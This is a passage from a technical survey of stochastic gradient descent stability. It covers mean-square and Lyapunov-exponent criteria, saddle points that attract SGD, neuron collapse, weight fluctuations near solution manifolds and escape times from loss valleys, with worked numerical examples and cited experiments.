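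Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, attributes the trace limit to a practical rule for adaptive filters in signal processing that predates its use for neural networks. The paper solves the case of a linear neuron that receives a fresh Gaussian input at every step. With the factor ½ in the squared loss, the largest stable learning rate lies between 2/(tr(H) + 2λ) and 2/tr(H), where λ is the sharpness. With 1,000 independent inputs of variance 1, the largest stable learning rate is 2/1002, or about 0.002, compared with 2 for gradient descent. The number of inputs matters much less if most of them vary little. When the variance of the i-th input is 1/i², the largest stable learning rate is about 0.61 with 100 or more inputs.

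For mini-batches on a quadratic loss, *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) gives an upper limit on the learning rate of 2B/tr(H), where B is the batch size and H is the Hessian. Valeyre finds that the limit stops growing with B once B exceeds the ratio of tr(H) to the sharpness, because the gradient descent limit is then lower.

### The exact threshold

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived an explicit threshold for any batch size and number of parameters. It applies to twice-differentiable interpolating solutions at which no example's Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The threshold has the same form as the one for gradient descent, with a generalised sharpness in place of the largest eigenvalue. A lower bound on this quantity comes from applying the one-dimensional condition along each direction v separately. If aᵥ is the mean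 curvature along v and sᵥ its spread across examples, stability requires

aᵥ + p·sᵥ²/aᵥ ≤ 2/η for every direction v with positive curvature

The exact value also accounts for displacements spread over several directions. It comes from a matrix with D² rows, or about 2.7 trillion for a network with 1.65 million parameters, so in practice only bounds like this one are computable.

The formula implies that increasing the batch size B never lowers the largest stable learning rate. It also implies that SGD with batch size B has the same limit as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 32, p is about 0.03.

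Mulayoff and Michaeli tested this on networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits. With batch sizes of 32 or more, the sharpness at convergence was almost equal to 2/η, as it would be for gradient descent. With batch sizes of 1 and 2, the sharpness was much lower than 2/η at large learning rates, but their lower bound on the generalised sharpness was close to 2/η over a wide range of learning rates. They used large initial weights and a gradually rising learning rate to push SGD out of unstable regions until it reached the first stable one. The results are therefore evidence of where the stability limit lies, but they don't establish that ordinary training ends there.

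A batch size of 32 is not always enough to make SGD behave like gradient descent. Mulayoff and Michaeli's estimate of the required batch size grows with the differences between the examples' Hessians. In Valeyre's neuron with 1,000 equal inputs, the largest stable learning rate with a batch size of 32 would be only about 3% of that for gradient descent.

Most of these results are for squared loss, or use it in their tests. Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues (2024), in *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry*, proved a condition for instability that applies to any loss averaged over examples, provided that the solution minimises the loss on each of them. This excludes pure cross-entropy, but they apply their result to a variant called label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. Their condition uses a coherence measure σ,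 which is 1 when the examples' Hessians act in perpendicular directions and larger when they overlap. The solution is unstable if the sharpness exceeds either 2/η or

(σ/η) · (n/B − 1)^(−½)

For 100 examples, a batch size of 1 and σ = 1, the second limit is about 0.1/η. This limit can be loose when the batch is much smaller than the dataset. If the loss is squared error and the examples in this case have perpendicular output gradients of equal length, the trace limit rules out any sharpness above 0.02/η. Dexter and colleagues tested their condition only on artificial quadratic losses with 100 examples, and they leave measuring σ in real networks to future work.

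Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that this loosens the stability limit when batches are large and tightens it when they are small. With large batches, the limit on sharpness rises from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η, which is nearly double at the common setting β = 0.9. With small batches, where noise dominates, SGD with momentum has approximately the same stability condition as plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − β), which is ten times higher at β = 0.9.

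### Why stability doesn't choose the solution

These conditions all rule out some solutions but usually leave many. A solution that is stable at one learning rate is also stable in mean square at every smaller one. The flat solutions that gradient descent reached with large learning rates were therefore also stable at η = 0.01, yet training at that rate ended at much sharper ones. In the Fashion-MNIST runs, the average sharpness at η = 0.01 was 53.5, far below the limit of 200 but far above the sharpness of the flattest solutions found. The starting point and the path of training must also have affected where it ended.

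The linearised equations also cannot be used to predict where SGD goes after it leaves an unstable solution. They predict unbounded growth, whereas a real network can move to a flatter part of the loss surface and settle there. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that gradient descent has a known mechanism for stabilising itself in this way, but they leave open whether SGD has one.

The equations also don't describe movement along the solution manifold. At an interpolating solution, every example's Hessian is zero in the flat directions, so linearised SGD leaves the displacement in those directions unchanged. Wu and Su observed the trace falling throughout training, until it was below 2/η, in a two-layer network with 100 hidden units trained on 300 examples. Stability explains why the final value was below this limit, but not why the trace fell steadily.

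The quadratic approximation holds only locally. Meterez and colleagues tested it on a language model with 150 million parameters by replacing the loss at intermediate checkpoints with a quadratic approximation and continuing training. From the checkpoint at 90% of training, the approximation predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for a further 8.4% to 10% of the training data, depending on the batch size. From the halfway checkpoint, it stayed that accurate for at most 1.9% of the data. The model was trained with cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser and had not interpolated its data, so the test is stronger evidence for the approximation late in training than for any particular limit for SGD.

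The mean-square criterion averages over all possible runs, so a few runs with very large deviations can make the average grow while most runs return to the solution. According to *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), typical runs can stay bounded at curvatures above 2/η, even though the mean-square limit for SGD is below 2/η.

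## Can SGD settle where its average deviation grows?

SGD can converge to a solution that is unstable in mean square, even in a problem with one parameter and two examples. Suppose the two examples' losses have curvatures 1 and 3 at a solution that fits both. With a learning rate of 0.9 and a batch size of 1, a step multiplies the deviation from the solution by 0.1 if SGD draws the first example and by −1.7 if it draws the second. The squares of these factors average 1.45, so the expected squared deviation grows by 45% per step.

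But a long run draws each example about half the time, and one step on each multiplies the size of the deviation by 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17. The logarithm of that size changes by an average of ½(ln 0.1 + ln 1.7) ≈ −0.89 per step, so by the law of large numbers almost every run converges.

After 20 steps, the expected squared deviation is about 1,690 times its starting value. About 93% of this comes from the single sequence in which SGD picks the second example every time, which has a probability of about one in a million and multiplies the squared deviation by 1.65 billion. Only about one run in 780 ends further from the solution than it started. A run that draws each example ten times ends with about 0.00000002 of its original deviation.

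In this example, the mean-square limit on the learning rate is 0.8, but typical SGD runs converge at any rate below 4/3, which exceeds even full-batch gradient descent's limit of 1. At η = 1.2, gradient descent multiplies the deviation by −1.4 each step and diverges. SGD multiplies it by either −0.2 or −2.6, and one step with each factor roughly halves its size.

### The Lyapunov exponent

With many parameters, a linearised step on example i multiplies the displacement by the matrix I − ηHᵢ, where Hᵢ is that example's Hessian. The effect of a product of matrices depends on their order, so averaging the logarithms of their individual sizes doesn't give the growth rate. The Lyapunov exponent uses the size of the whole product:

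Λ = lim (1/k) log ‖(I − ηHᵢₖ) ⋯ (I − ηHᵢ₁)‖ as k → ∞

Here i₁, i₂, … are the examples SGD draws, and the norm is the largest factor by which the product stretches any displacement in the restoring directions. The definition excludes the flat directions because every step leaves displacements along them unchanged, so including them would prevent Λ from being negative. The Furstenberg–Kesten theorem shows that the limit exists and is the same for almost every sequence of draws.

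In one dimension, Λ is the average logarithm of the step factors. For full-batch gradient descent, every matrix in the product is the same, so Λ is the logarithm of the largest |1 − ηλ| over the positive eigenvalues λ of the Hessian. Λ is negative exactly when the sharpness is below 2/η.

### When a solution can be a limit of SGD

Chemnitz and Engel proved that the sign of Λ determines whether SGD can converge to a solution or to points arbitrarily close to it. If Λ is negative, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a point in any patch of the solution manifold around the solution, however small. If Λ is positive, there is a patch around the solution in which SGD has zero probability of converging. The theorem doesn't cover Λ = 0 or give the size of the positive probability.

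The theorem covers networks that are smooth functions of their parameters and have one output, trained with squared loss or something similar and a batch size of 1. The output gradients gᵢ must be linearly independent at every solution. The starting point must come from a distribution that spreads over the whole parameter space, such as a normal distribution, and a step must not squash a region of positive volume into one of zero volume. The solution must also be regular, which means two things:

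- No squared gradient length |gᵢ|² is exactly 1/η or 2/η.
- The examples cannot be split into two groups such that every gradient in one group is perpendicular to every gradient in the other.

Almost any set of gradients meets these last two conditions. Smoothness is more restrictive because it excludes ReLU, and requiring exact interpolation excludes cross-entropy. Chemnitz and Engel expect most of the proof to carry over to larger batches, but leave the right definition of regularity for that case to future work.

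When Λ is negative, the proof groups the steps into blocks long enough that the average logarithm of the growth over a block is negative, even after allowing for the error of the linear approximation. The law of large numbers then shows that after k steps the distance from the manifold is at most Cγᵏ times the starting distance, with γ below 1. The constant C is finite for almost every sequence of draws, but no single upper bound on C holds for all of them, because a run can begin with many steps that increase the distance. A run that starts close enough to the manifold for its value of C never leaves the neighbourhood. Its movements along the manifold shrink as it gets closer to the manifold, so they add up to a finite total and the run converges to a nearby solution.

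For positive Λ, a proof must deal with starting points that might still converge for a particular sequence of draws. Chemnitz and Engel construct a function that grows like |x|⁻ᵖ as the displacement x from the manifold approaches zero, for some small p. Near the solution, the expected value of this function falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step. The function stays above a positive minimum while a run is close to the solution, so the probability of staying close must fall to zero.

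A negative exponent is a weaker requirement than mean-square stability. The average logarithm of the squared deviation is never more than the logarithm of the average squared deviation, so mean-square stability implies that Λ is at most zero. The converse fails because, in the example with curvatures 1 and 3, the exponent is negative but the average squared deviation grows. The theorem doesn't cover that example, since two gradients in one dimension can't be independent. Chemnitz and Engel use a similar one-dimensional example and conclude only that it suggests such solutions exist in networks.

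Chemnitz and colleagues define what it means for SGD to stay near a solution θ*. They call θ* locally stable if it has an open neighbourhood U in parameter space, called a stable neighbourhood, that meets a condition for every patch V of the manifold around θ*, however small. For each V, there must be a set of starting points with positive volume from which SGD has a positive probability of staying in U forever and converging to a point in V. The definition doesn't require every starting point in U to work, or the probability to be close to 1.

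In the example with curvatures 1 and 3, SGD will probably stay near the minimum if it starts close enough. The average of 0.1^1.25 and 1.7^1.25 is just below 1, so the expected value of |x|^1.25 never rises. Doob's inequality then implies that the chance of the deviation ever growing R-fold is at most R^(−1.25), which is about 6% for tenfold growth and 0.02% for thousandfold growth.

### Gaps between stable learning rates

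In *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) use a closely related criterion, stability in probability. A point is stable in this sense if, for every distance ε, the probability that SGD is further than ε from the point tends to zero. They show that linearised SGD converges in this sense from every starting point exactly when Λ is negative, setting aside the case Λ = 0.

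Raising the learning rate can make a solution lose this kind of stability and then regain it, which can't happen with mean-square stability. Suppose two examples have curvatures 1 and 9. The solution is stable in probability if

|(1 − η)(1 − 9η)| < 1

SGD settles at the minimum when the learning rate η is below about 0.26 or between 0.85 and 1.11, but not when it is between 0.26 and 0.85. When η is close to 1, a step on the first example nearly cancels the displacement from the minimum, which offsets the roughly eightfold growth from a step on the second. Mean-square stability is lost at about 0.24 and does not return at higher learning rates.

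Ziyin and colleagues mapped how SGD behaves near a simple saddle point at different learning rates and noise levels. With 100 training examples, the boundaries between stable and unstable regions looked like fractals, and they became smoother as the dataset grew. The logarithm in the stability condition can produce such patterns because it goes to minus infinity whenever η is the reciprocal of one example's curvature, which creates windows of stability. Each example contributes only 1/n of the average over n examples, so these windows shrink rapidly as n grows. They should also matter less in a network with many restoring directions, where a step on one example can cancel the displacement only along that example's gradient.

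### Saddle points that attract SGD

At a saddle point, the gradient of the training loss is zero, but the loss falls in at least one direction. Gradient descent normally escapes along that direction. SGD may not escape if the gradient noise also vanishes there. Ziyin and colleagues call a saddle Type-II if every example's gradient is zero in the directions where the loss doesn't curve upwards.

The two-parameter network that multiplies its input by u and then by v has such a saddle at u = v = 0. Suppose one training example has input 1 and target 1, and the other has input −1 and target 0.8. The best fit is uv = 0.1, so the loss falls if u and v both grow from zero. Near the saddle, a step on the first example multiplies u + v by 1 + η, and a step on the second multiplies it by 1 − 0.8η.

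At η = 0.5, these factors are 1.5 and 0.6. Their average is 1.05, so the expected value of u + v grows by 5% per step, as it does under gradient descent. But their product is 0.9, so u + v shrinks by about 5% per step in a typical run. The difference u − v shrinks too, with factors of 0.5 and 1.4. A typical run that starts close enough to the saddle therefore converges to it, and the network outputs zero for every input. This happens for learning rates between 0.25 and about 1.46, while at lower rates SGD escapes the saddle.

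For small learning rates, Ziyin and colleagues derive an approximate condition for a saddle to attract SGD along one escape direction. If aᵢ is the curvature for example i in that direction, the condition is

η > −2 · (average of aᵢ) / (average of aᵢ²)

The curvatures in this example are −1 and 0.8, which give a threshold of about 0.244, close to the exact 0.25. Mean-square stability can't identify such points, because the expected displacement in linearised SGD follows gradient descent and so grows at any saddle with negative curvature.

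Ziyin and colleagues compared the two criteria in a network with one hidden unit, trained on 100 noisy data points. The loss had two minima, with sharpness of about 7.7 and 3.0, and a saddle at the origin. The mean-square criterion predicts that SGD starting at the sharper minimum will move to the flatter one as the learning rate rises. Instead, SGD moved to the saddle from either minimum and diverged at still higher learning rates. On new data, the saddle performed much better than the flatter minimum and only slightly worse than the sharper one. Large learning rates therefore don't always lead SGD to flatter minima, and the flattest minimum doesn't always perform best on new data.

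ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, showed a similar pattern. It was trained on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and some of the labels randomly changed. At some combinations of learning rate and label noise, the network's internal representations collapsed to a low rank, meaning they varied in only a few directions. Larger batches helped prevent this. With strong noise, test accuracy was highest near the boundary of the collapsed region. Networks with small initial weights start close to a Type-II saddle at zero, so this experiment provides more evidence about getting stuck early in training than about what happens after a network fits its data.

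### Stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, applied the same reasoning to individual neurons. They studied invariant sets, regions of parameter space that SGD can't leave once inside. If a neuron's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function gives zero for an input of zero, every example's gradient for those parameters is zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical parameters, every mini-batch changes them identically. In either case, the network behaves like a smaller one. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units has 512 invariant sets of the first kind, one for each neuron, and 130,816 of the second, one for each pair.

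To find out when noise pulls SGD towards these sets, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a continuous-time process. In one dimension, the displacement x from the set approximately follows

dx = −a x dt + ζ x dW

where a is the curvature of the loss, W is Brownian motion and ζ is the strength of the noise relative to x. The logarithm of x then changes at an average rate of −a − ½ζ². The noise lowers this rate because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. The set attracts SGD if a is greater than −½ζ², which can be true even if the loss pushes SGD away. Since ζ² is proportional to η/B, larger learning rates and smaller batches should strengthen the attraction.

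The simplest example has the loss ¼(x² − m)², with two minima at ±√m and a local maximum at zero. When the noise level ζ² reaches 2m, the process collapses onto the maximum, and simulations showed a sudden transition at this predicted level. In a network with a single hidden neuron and injected label noise, collapse depends on how strong the noise is relative to the correlation between inputs and targets, so a neuron that detects only a weak pattern is easier to eliminate.

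The continuous equation omits overshooting, so under it every minimum with positive curvature is attractive at any learning rate. It therefore can't replace the matrix product for judging whether fitted solutions are stable. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026), which builds on this work, also uses a continuous process in its analysis and ordinary SGD in its experiments.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They counted a neuron as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was at most 10% of their norms. After 100,000 steps, networks trained with higher learning rates usually had fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply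 where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. A ResNet-18 trained for a million steps had large clusters of nearly identical neurons in several layers.

They also tested whether collapse explains the benefit of keeping the learning rate high for a long time. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by about 10,000 steps. Continuing at 0.1 for longer before cutting the rate to 0.01 still gave higher final test accuracy, averaged over eight runs. The networks trained at 0.1 for longer also had fewer independent neurons when the rate was cut. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the loss of neurons caused the improvement. The number of independent neurons also changed with batch size in complicated ways, rather than following the steady trend the theory predicts from the ratio η/B.

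### Which criterion matters in a finite run?

The two criteria sometimes nearly agree. In Wu, Ma and E's toy problem, the Lyapunov exponent of the solution that SGD left becomes positive at a learning rate of about 0.560, barely above the mean-square limit, so SGD's escape is consistent with both criteria.

When the average deviation and the Lyapunov exponent give different predictions, the exponent describes what typical runs eventually do, but this can take many steps to show. With an exponent of −0.89, the typical deviation shrinks a millionfold in about 16 steps. In the saddle example at η = 0.5, the logarithm of u + v falls by an average of only 0.053 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The accumulated fall takes about 76 steps to match one standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Chemnitz and Engel point out that a run can also, with small probability, approach a solution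 with a positive exponent for a long time. If training stops early, the run can end near a solution that it would later have left.

The mean-square criterion is more informative about rare large excursions. These matter little once SGD is extremely close to an interpolating solution, because even a long run of unlucky batches leaves it nearby. They matter more if SGD starts near the edge of the region where the quadratic approximation holds, or if persistent noise keeps pushing it away from the solution, giving such runs many chances to start.

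The starting distance can also matter in ways neither criterion captures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, trained a network with two ReLU units on a task that made the units' weights nearly proportional, and then on a task that required them to differ. In the second task, only inputs that activate exactly one unit push the two apart. If the angle between their weight vectors is δ, such inputs have probability δ/π, and weight decay keeps shrinking the angle until one appears in a batch. With an angle of 0.00001 radians, batch size 16, learning rate 0.001 and weight-decay coefficient 0.05, all future batches combined will contain only about one such input on average.

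Zhao and colleagues proved that after long enough training on the first task, SGD very probably stays near proportional units for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. In one simulation, gradient descent on the average loss separated the units after a time equivalent to about 34,000 SGD steps, while four SGD runs remained stuck. A criterion based on linearised steps at exactly proportional units correctly predicts that SGD will get stuck in this case, but it also predicts this after a short first task, when SGD with small enough steps escapes.

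The exponent is hard to compute for a large network. Chemnitz and Engel show that it depends only on the inner products gᵢ · gⱼ, so n × n matrices can replace D × D ones. With 50,000 examples and one output, each matrix still has 2.5 billion entries. Following a single displacement through many linearised steps avoids storing these matrices, but a stable solution can have an exponent so close to zero that the displacement shrinks very slowly. Under gradient descent with η = 0.1, a restoring direction with curvature 0.0001 keeps the exponent at −0.00001 or above, so the displacement may need 100,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e.

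Ziyin and colleagues estimated the exponent directly only for a system with two parameters, averaging 800 runs of up to 5,000 steps for each learning rate. For larger networks, they ignored the off-diagonal entries of each example's Hessian, which turns the problem into many one-dimensional ones. This approximation predicted the onset of low-rank collapse well in networks with 200 inputs, 200 hidden units and 200 outputs. Chemnitz and Engel leave open how the exponent changes as real networks train.

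## How far does SGD stray from the set of solutions?

When the gradient noise fades with the loss, a run that stays near a stable solution gets closer to the solution manifold until its distance falls to zero. Label noise and other lasting noise keep SGD fluctuating around the manifold by an amount that depends on the noise, the curvature and the learning rate.

### The balance between noise and pull

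Take one restoring direction with curvature λ, and let c be the variance of the gradient noise along it. A step turns the displacement x into

(1 − ηλ)x − ηξ

where ξ is the noise, with mean zero. The noise is independent of x, so the variance V of the displacement becomes

(1 − ηλ)²V + η²c

The pull towards the manifold shrinks the existing spread, and the noise adds new spread. The two balance when

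V = ηc / (λ(2 − ηλ))

With injected label noise of variance σ² and a batch size of 1, c is σ²λ, so most of the dependence on curvature cancels:

V = ησ² / (2 − ηλ)

For η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the results are:

| Curvature λ | Settled variance | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | about 500 |
| 1 | 0.013 | about 5 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 1 |

The curvature rises a thousandfold, but the variance only doubles. The variance increases because SGD overshoots, and it goes to infinity as λ approaches 20, the stability limit of gradient descent (2/η).

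The settling times differ far more. If SGD starts on the manifold, the variance after t steps is V(1 − (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ), where V is the settled variance. When ηλ is small, the gap to V shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(2ηλ) steps. At λ = 10, where ηλ = 1, each step cancels the previous displacement and leaves only the latest noise, so the variance reaches V after one step.

The variances add up over all restoring directions, so the total distance can be large even when the spread in each direction is small. With 50,000 restoring directions and a variance of 0.0125 in each, the typical distance from the manifold is 25. This raises the loss only slightly if most of the directions are weakly curved. If the Hessian trace is 1, for example, the fluctuations raise the loss by only about 0.006. But the average curvature is then 0.00002, and a direction with that curvature needs about 250,000 steps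 to settle, which is longer than many training runs.

### Why sharper directions can fluctuate more

Feng and Tu (2020) found in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* that the weights of real networks fluctuate much more in sharper directions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, using cross-entropy, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50. Once the loss was falling only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers at every step for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They then used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along each.

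The weights drifted steadily along the first direction because moving that way widened the gap between the scores of the right and wrong classes, which kept lowering the cross-entropy loss. Their movement along the other directions resembled a random walk. More than 90% of the variance outside the first direction lay in the next few dozen.

Feng and Tu measured the flatness F of a direction as the width of the interval in which the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its minimum. The variance of the weights along a direction was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, so doubling F cut the variance to about a sixteenth. Since F is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature, the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature. For a particle in thermal equilibrium, the variance instead increases with flatness, in proportion to F².

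This inverse variance-flatness relation also appeared in their tests with a deeper network, with convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with momentum and the Adam optimiser. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports an inverse relation for dropout noise too.

Much of the disagreement with the label-noise formula can come from measuring the variance before it settles. Before the pull toward the solutions has much effect, the variance after t steps is about η²ct, so it grows faster in directions with stronger noise. In the example above, the variances after 50 steps are 0.0012, 0.013 and 0.025. The sharpest direction has about 20 times the variance of the flattest, although the variances differ only by a factor of two once they settle.

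Feng and Tu's explanation of the inverse relation assumes times much shorter than the settling time. With the standard 60,000 MNIST training images, their ten epochs contain 12,000 steps, too few for any direction with curvature below about 0.0004 to settle. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the relation to directions that are still spreading.

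The relation also depends on how the noise varies with curvature. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, modelled each mini-batch loss as a randomly shifted copy of the full loss. A shift changes the gradient in proportion to the curvature, so the noise variance is proportional to λ². When ηλ is small, three simple noise laws give:

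| Noise variance c | Variance while still spreading | Settled variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same in all directions | Same in all directions | Proportional to 1/λ, or F² |
| Proportional to λ | Proportional to λ, or F⁻² | Same in all directions |
| Proportional to λ² | Proportional to λ², or F⁻⁴ | Proportional to λ, or F⁻² |

Feng and Tu's theory predicts F⁻², as in the middle row, and they attribute the gap between this and the measured F⁻⁴ to their approximations. In directions that are still spreading, only noise proportional to λ² would give F⁻⁴. Zhang, Yang and Tu later measured an exponent of λ of up to 1.4 for cross-entropy, which would give F⁻²·⁸ and close less than half of the gap.

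Two features of the experiment may have steepened the relation. Principal component analysis picks the directions in which a particular run traveled furthest, so it finds unequal variances even in a random walk with no preferred direction. Feng and Tu also used every training image once per epoch. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the errors in the mini-batch gradients add up to zero over the epoch, which limits the spread most in directions that respond slowly. Ignashin and colleagues found that, in a network with 386 parameters, using each example once per epoch gave a much smaller variance than drawing every batch independently. Most formulas for the settled variance assume independent batches, so they probably overestimate the fluctuations in ordinary training. Injected label noise doesn't cancel this way because it is redrawn at every step.

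The inverse relation can also hold after the fluctuations have settled. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derived it for a two-layer linear network, where the weights of each layer affect the loss's curvature with respect to the other layer's weights. In a one-layer linear network, the fluctuations differed between directions but the loss was effectively equally curved in all of them, so the relation didn't appear. These networks have fewer parameters than training examples. They point out that with more parameters than examples, both the noise and the fluctuations vanish in the long run.

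### Discrete steps and Brownian motion

Many analyses model SGD as a particle moving down the training loss under Brownian noise. In the usual version, a Langevin equation, the particle moves continuously and so can't overshoot. Ignashin and colleagues instead derived how the distribution of the parameters changes from one discrete step to the next. To second order in the learning rate η, their equation contains an extra term proportional to the square of the full gradient.

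The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Let Γ be the variance of the curvature between mini-batches, and c the noise variance at the solution. The settled variances are

discrete SGD: V = ηc / (2λ − ηλ² − ηΓ)

Brownian approximation: V = ηc / (2λ − ηΓ)

In the label-noise example, where Γ is zero, the Brownian approximation gives a variance of 0.0125 at all three curvatures. That value is accurate at λ = 0.01 but half the correct value at λ = 10. The approximation also predicts a finite variance at any curvature, however large.

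The discrete formula goes to infinity when λ + Γ/λ reaches 2/η, which is the limit for mean-square stability. When Γ is positive, the Brownian approximation also has a limit, but at a higher learning rate η. Between the two limits, the approximation predicts a settled variance while the true variance grows exponentially. The two agree as η goes to zero, and adding the squared gradient to the strength of the Brownian noise corrects the settled variance at finite η.

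Ignashin and colleagues tested the discrete formula on a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They trained it with SGD on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until its validation loss levelled off, and then took 100 steps with the full gradient. From that point they started 50 independent SGD runs at each of the learning rates 0.001, 0.005 and 0.010. They measured how far the runs spread along the 20 sharpest directions they could identify, which had curvatures between 46.5 and 55.8.

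The variance levelled off within about ten steps at the lowest learning rate and almost immediately at the highest. With the noise strength fitted to the results at 0.001 and kept the same for the other two rates, the discrete formula predicted the variance with a median error below 10%. The Brownian approximation was within 3% of the discrete formula at 0.001, but about 23% below the measured variance at 0.010. Overshooting should cause a gap of about this size. When Γ is small, the curvature is 50 and the learning rate is 0.01, the Brownian approximation predicts 75% (1.5/2) of the discrete formula's variance.

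The settled variance was also roughly the same in all 20 directions, as the theory predicts, but the curvatures of those directions differed by only 20%, so this is a weak test. The model was far from fitting its data. Its validation loss of 6.63 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.13% for the correct next token, and the Hessian still had negative eigenvalues. The experiment therefore supports the formula for sharp directions in general but doesn't test it at an interpolating solution.

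The theory also predicts that the variance keeps growing in nearly flat directions, where it is approximately

γη²t(λ + ε)

after t steps. Here γ sets the overall strength of the noise, and ε is a small noise floor that Ignashin and colleagues assume, to deal with directions of slightly negative curvature. At zero curvature, all the growth comes from ε. With label noise at an interpolating solution, ε would be zero, because the noise has no component in the flat directions.

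Runs spread steadily along nearly flat directions in both the 386-parameter network and a language model with about 960 parameters. In both, some of these directions had slightly negative curvature, which pushes runs apart even without a noise floor. Flat directions in the larger model could not be examined. The measurements therefore don't show that noise alone makes SGD diffuse along a solution manifold at a steady rate.

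### When the distribution isn't Gaussian

The average position of many runs and their spread also influence each other. In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray derive a pair of equations for the mean m and the covariance matrix S of the parameters. The mean moves downhill on an effective loss

L(m) + ½ tr(S H(m))

where the second term is the average extra loss due to the spread. When computing the slope, they hold S fixed, so the spread pushes the mean towards lower curvature. This is one way to describe the drift that fluctuations cause along the manifold.

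The covariance equation includes the effect of overshooting. Near a minimum of a quadratic loss, its steady-state solution exactly matches that of discrete SGD, and both diverge when the curvature reaches 2/η. If the curvature varies between batches, they diverge at a lower curvature, set by the mean-square limit.

To close the equations, Schmid and Murray assume the parameters have a nearly Gaussian distribution, which the mean and covariance describe completely. They tested this in a network with 4,753 parameters that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, following 256 runs for 200 steps from the same point partway through training. With batch sizes of 256 or more, the equations predicted the total variance to within 10%. With smaller batches, the error grew as the distribution developed heavier tails, and at a batch size of 32 some runs diverged. In a linear network with eight parameters,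 the equations overestimated the peak variance, and the error grew as the distribution became more skewed.

The heavy tails arise because each batch multiplies the displacement by a different random factor. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 3 and a learning rate of 0.9, typical deviations shrink but their average square grows. If noise keeps adding new deviations, the runs settle into a distribution with infinite variance. The chance of a deviation larger than R falls only as about R⁻¹·²⁵, so deviations larger than 10R are about 18 times rarer than those larger than R. The variance measured over a few hundred runs then depends mostly on the most extreme runs, but the median distance would still be a meaningful measure of typical size.

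The equations need a covariance matrix with as many rows as the network has parameters, so the tests only covered networks with up to a few thousand parameters. It is unknown whether the equations work for large networks.

### How long SGD stays in one valley

SGD may leave a valley even after its variance settles. In the quadratic approximation, the valley's walls rise without limit, but a real valley may have a pass into another one. If the noise persists, SGD will eventually get enough pushes in the same direction to cross it.

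In one dimension, with a constant noise variance s² and a small learning rate, the long-run probability of being at a point with loss L is proportional to exp(−2L/(ηs²)). If the pass is a height Δ above the bottom of the valley, the time to cross it is roughly

exp(2Δ/(ηs²))

Halving the learning rate therefore squares the waiting time. If 2Δ/s² is 1, the formula gives about 22,000 steps at η = 0.1 and about 485 million at η = 0.05, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

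*The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this using large-deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events. For any small margin δ, the expected number of steps to get close to the global minimum lies between exp((E − δ)/η) and exp((E + δ)/η) once the learning rate η is small enough. The energy E depends on the loss landscape, the noise and the starting point.

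Of the traps SGD is likely enough to enter, the hardest to escape determines E, even if it isn't on the direct route to the global minimum. One example is a function of two variables with three valleys. SGD starts in the middle valley, and the global minimum is in the valley on one side. Some runs first fall into the valley on the other side, which is deeper than the middle one, and the time they take to leave it dominates the average time to reach the global minimum. In 500 runs at each of several learning rates η, the logarithm of this average rose almost linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

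The theorem requires that:

- the loss is smooth, and both the loss and the length of its gradient go to infinity far from the origin;
- the points with zero gradient form finitely many connected pieces;
- the noise has Gaussian-like or lighter tails and some variance in every direction at every point;
- SGD can get from any of the pieces to any other at a finite cost, a condition that holds automatically with enough noise.

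The lower bound also holds only if the global minimum attracts SGD strongly enough. If every local minimum is global, E is zero and the expected time grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η.

Overparameterised networks often break these conditions. In the two-parameter network, the solution curve uv = 1 extends to infinity with zero loss, so the loss doesn't grow in every direction. Weight decay can fix this, and Azizian and colleagues include it in their example of a training loss that meets their assumptions. The noise condition is a bigger obstacle, because mini-batch noise vanishes at an interpolating solution and label noise has no variance there in the flat directions.

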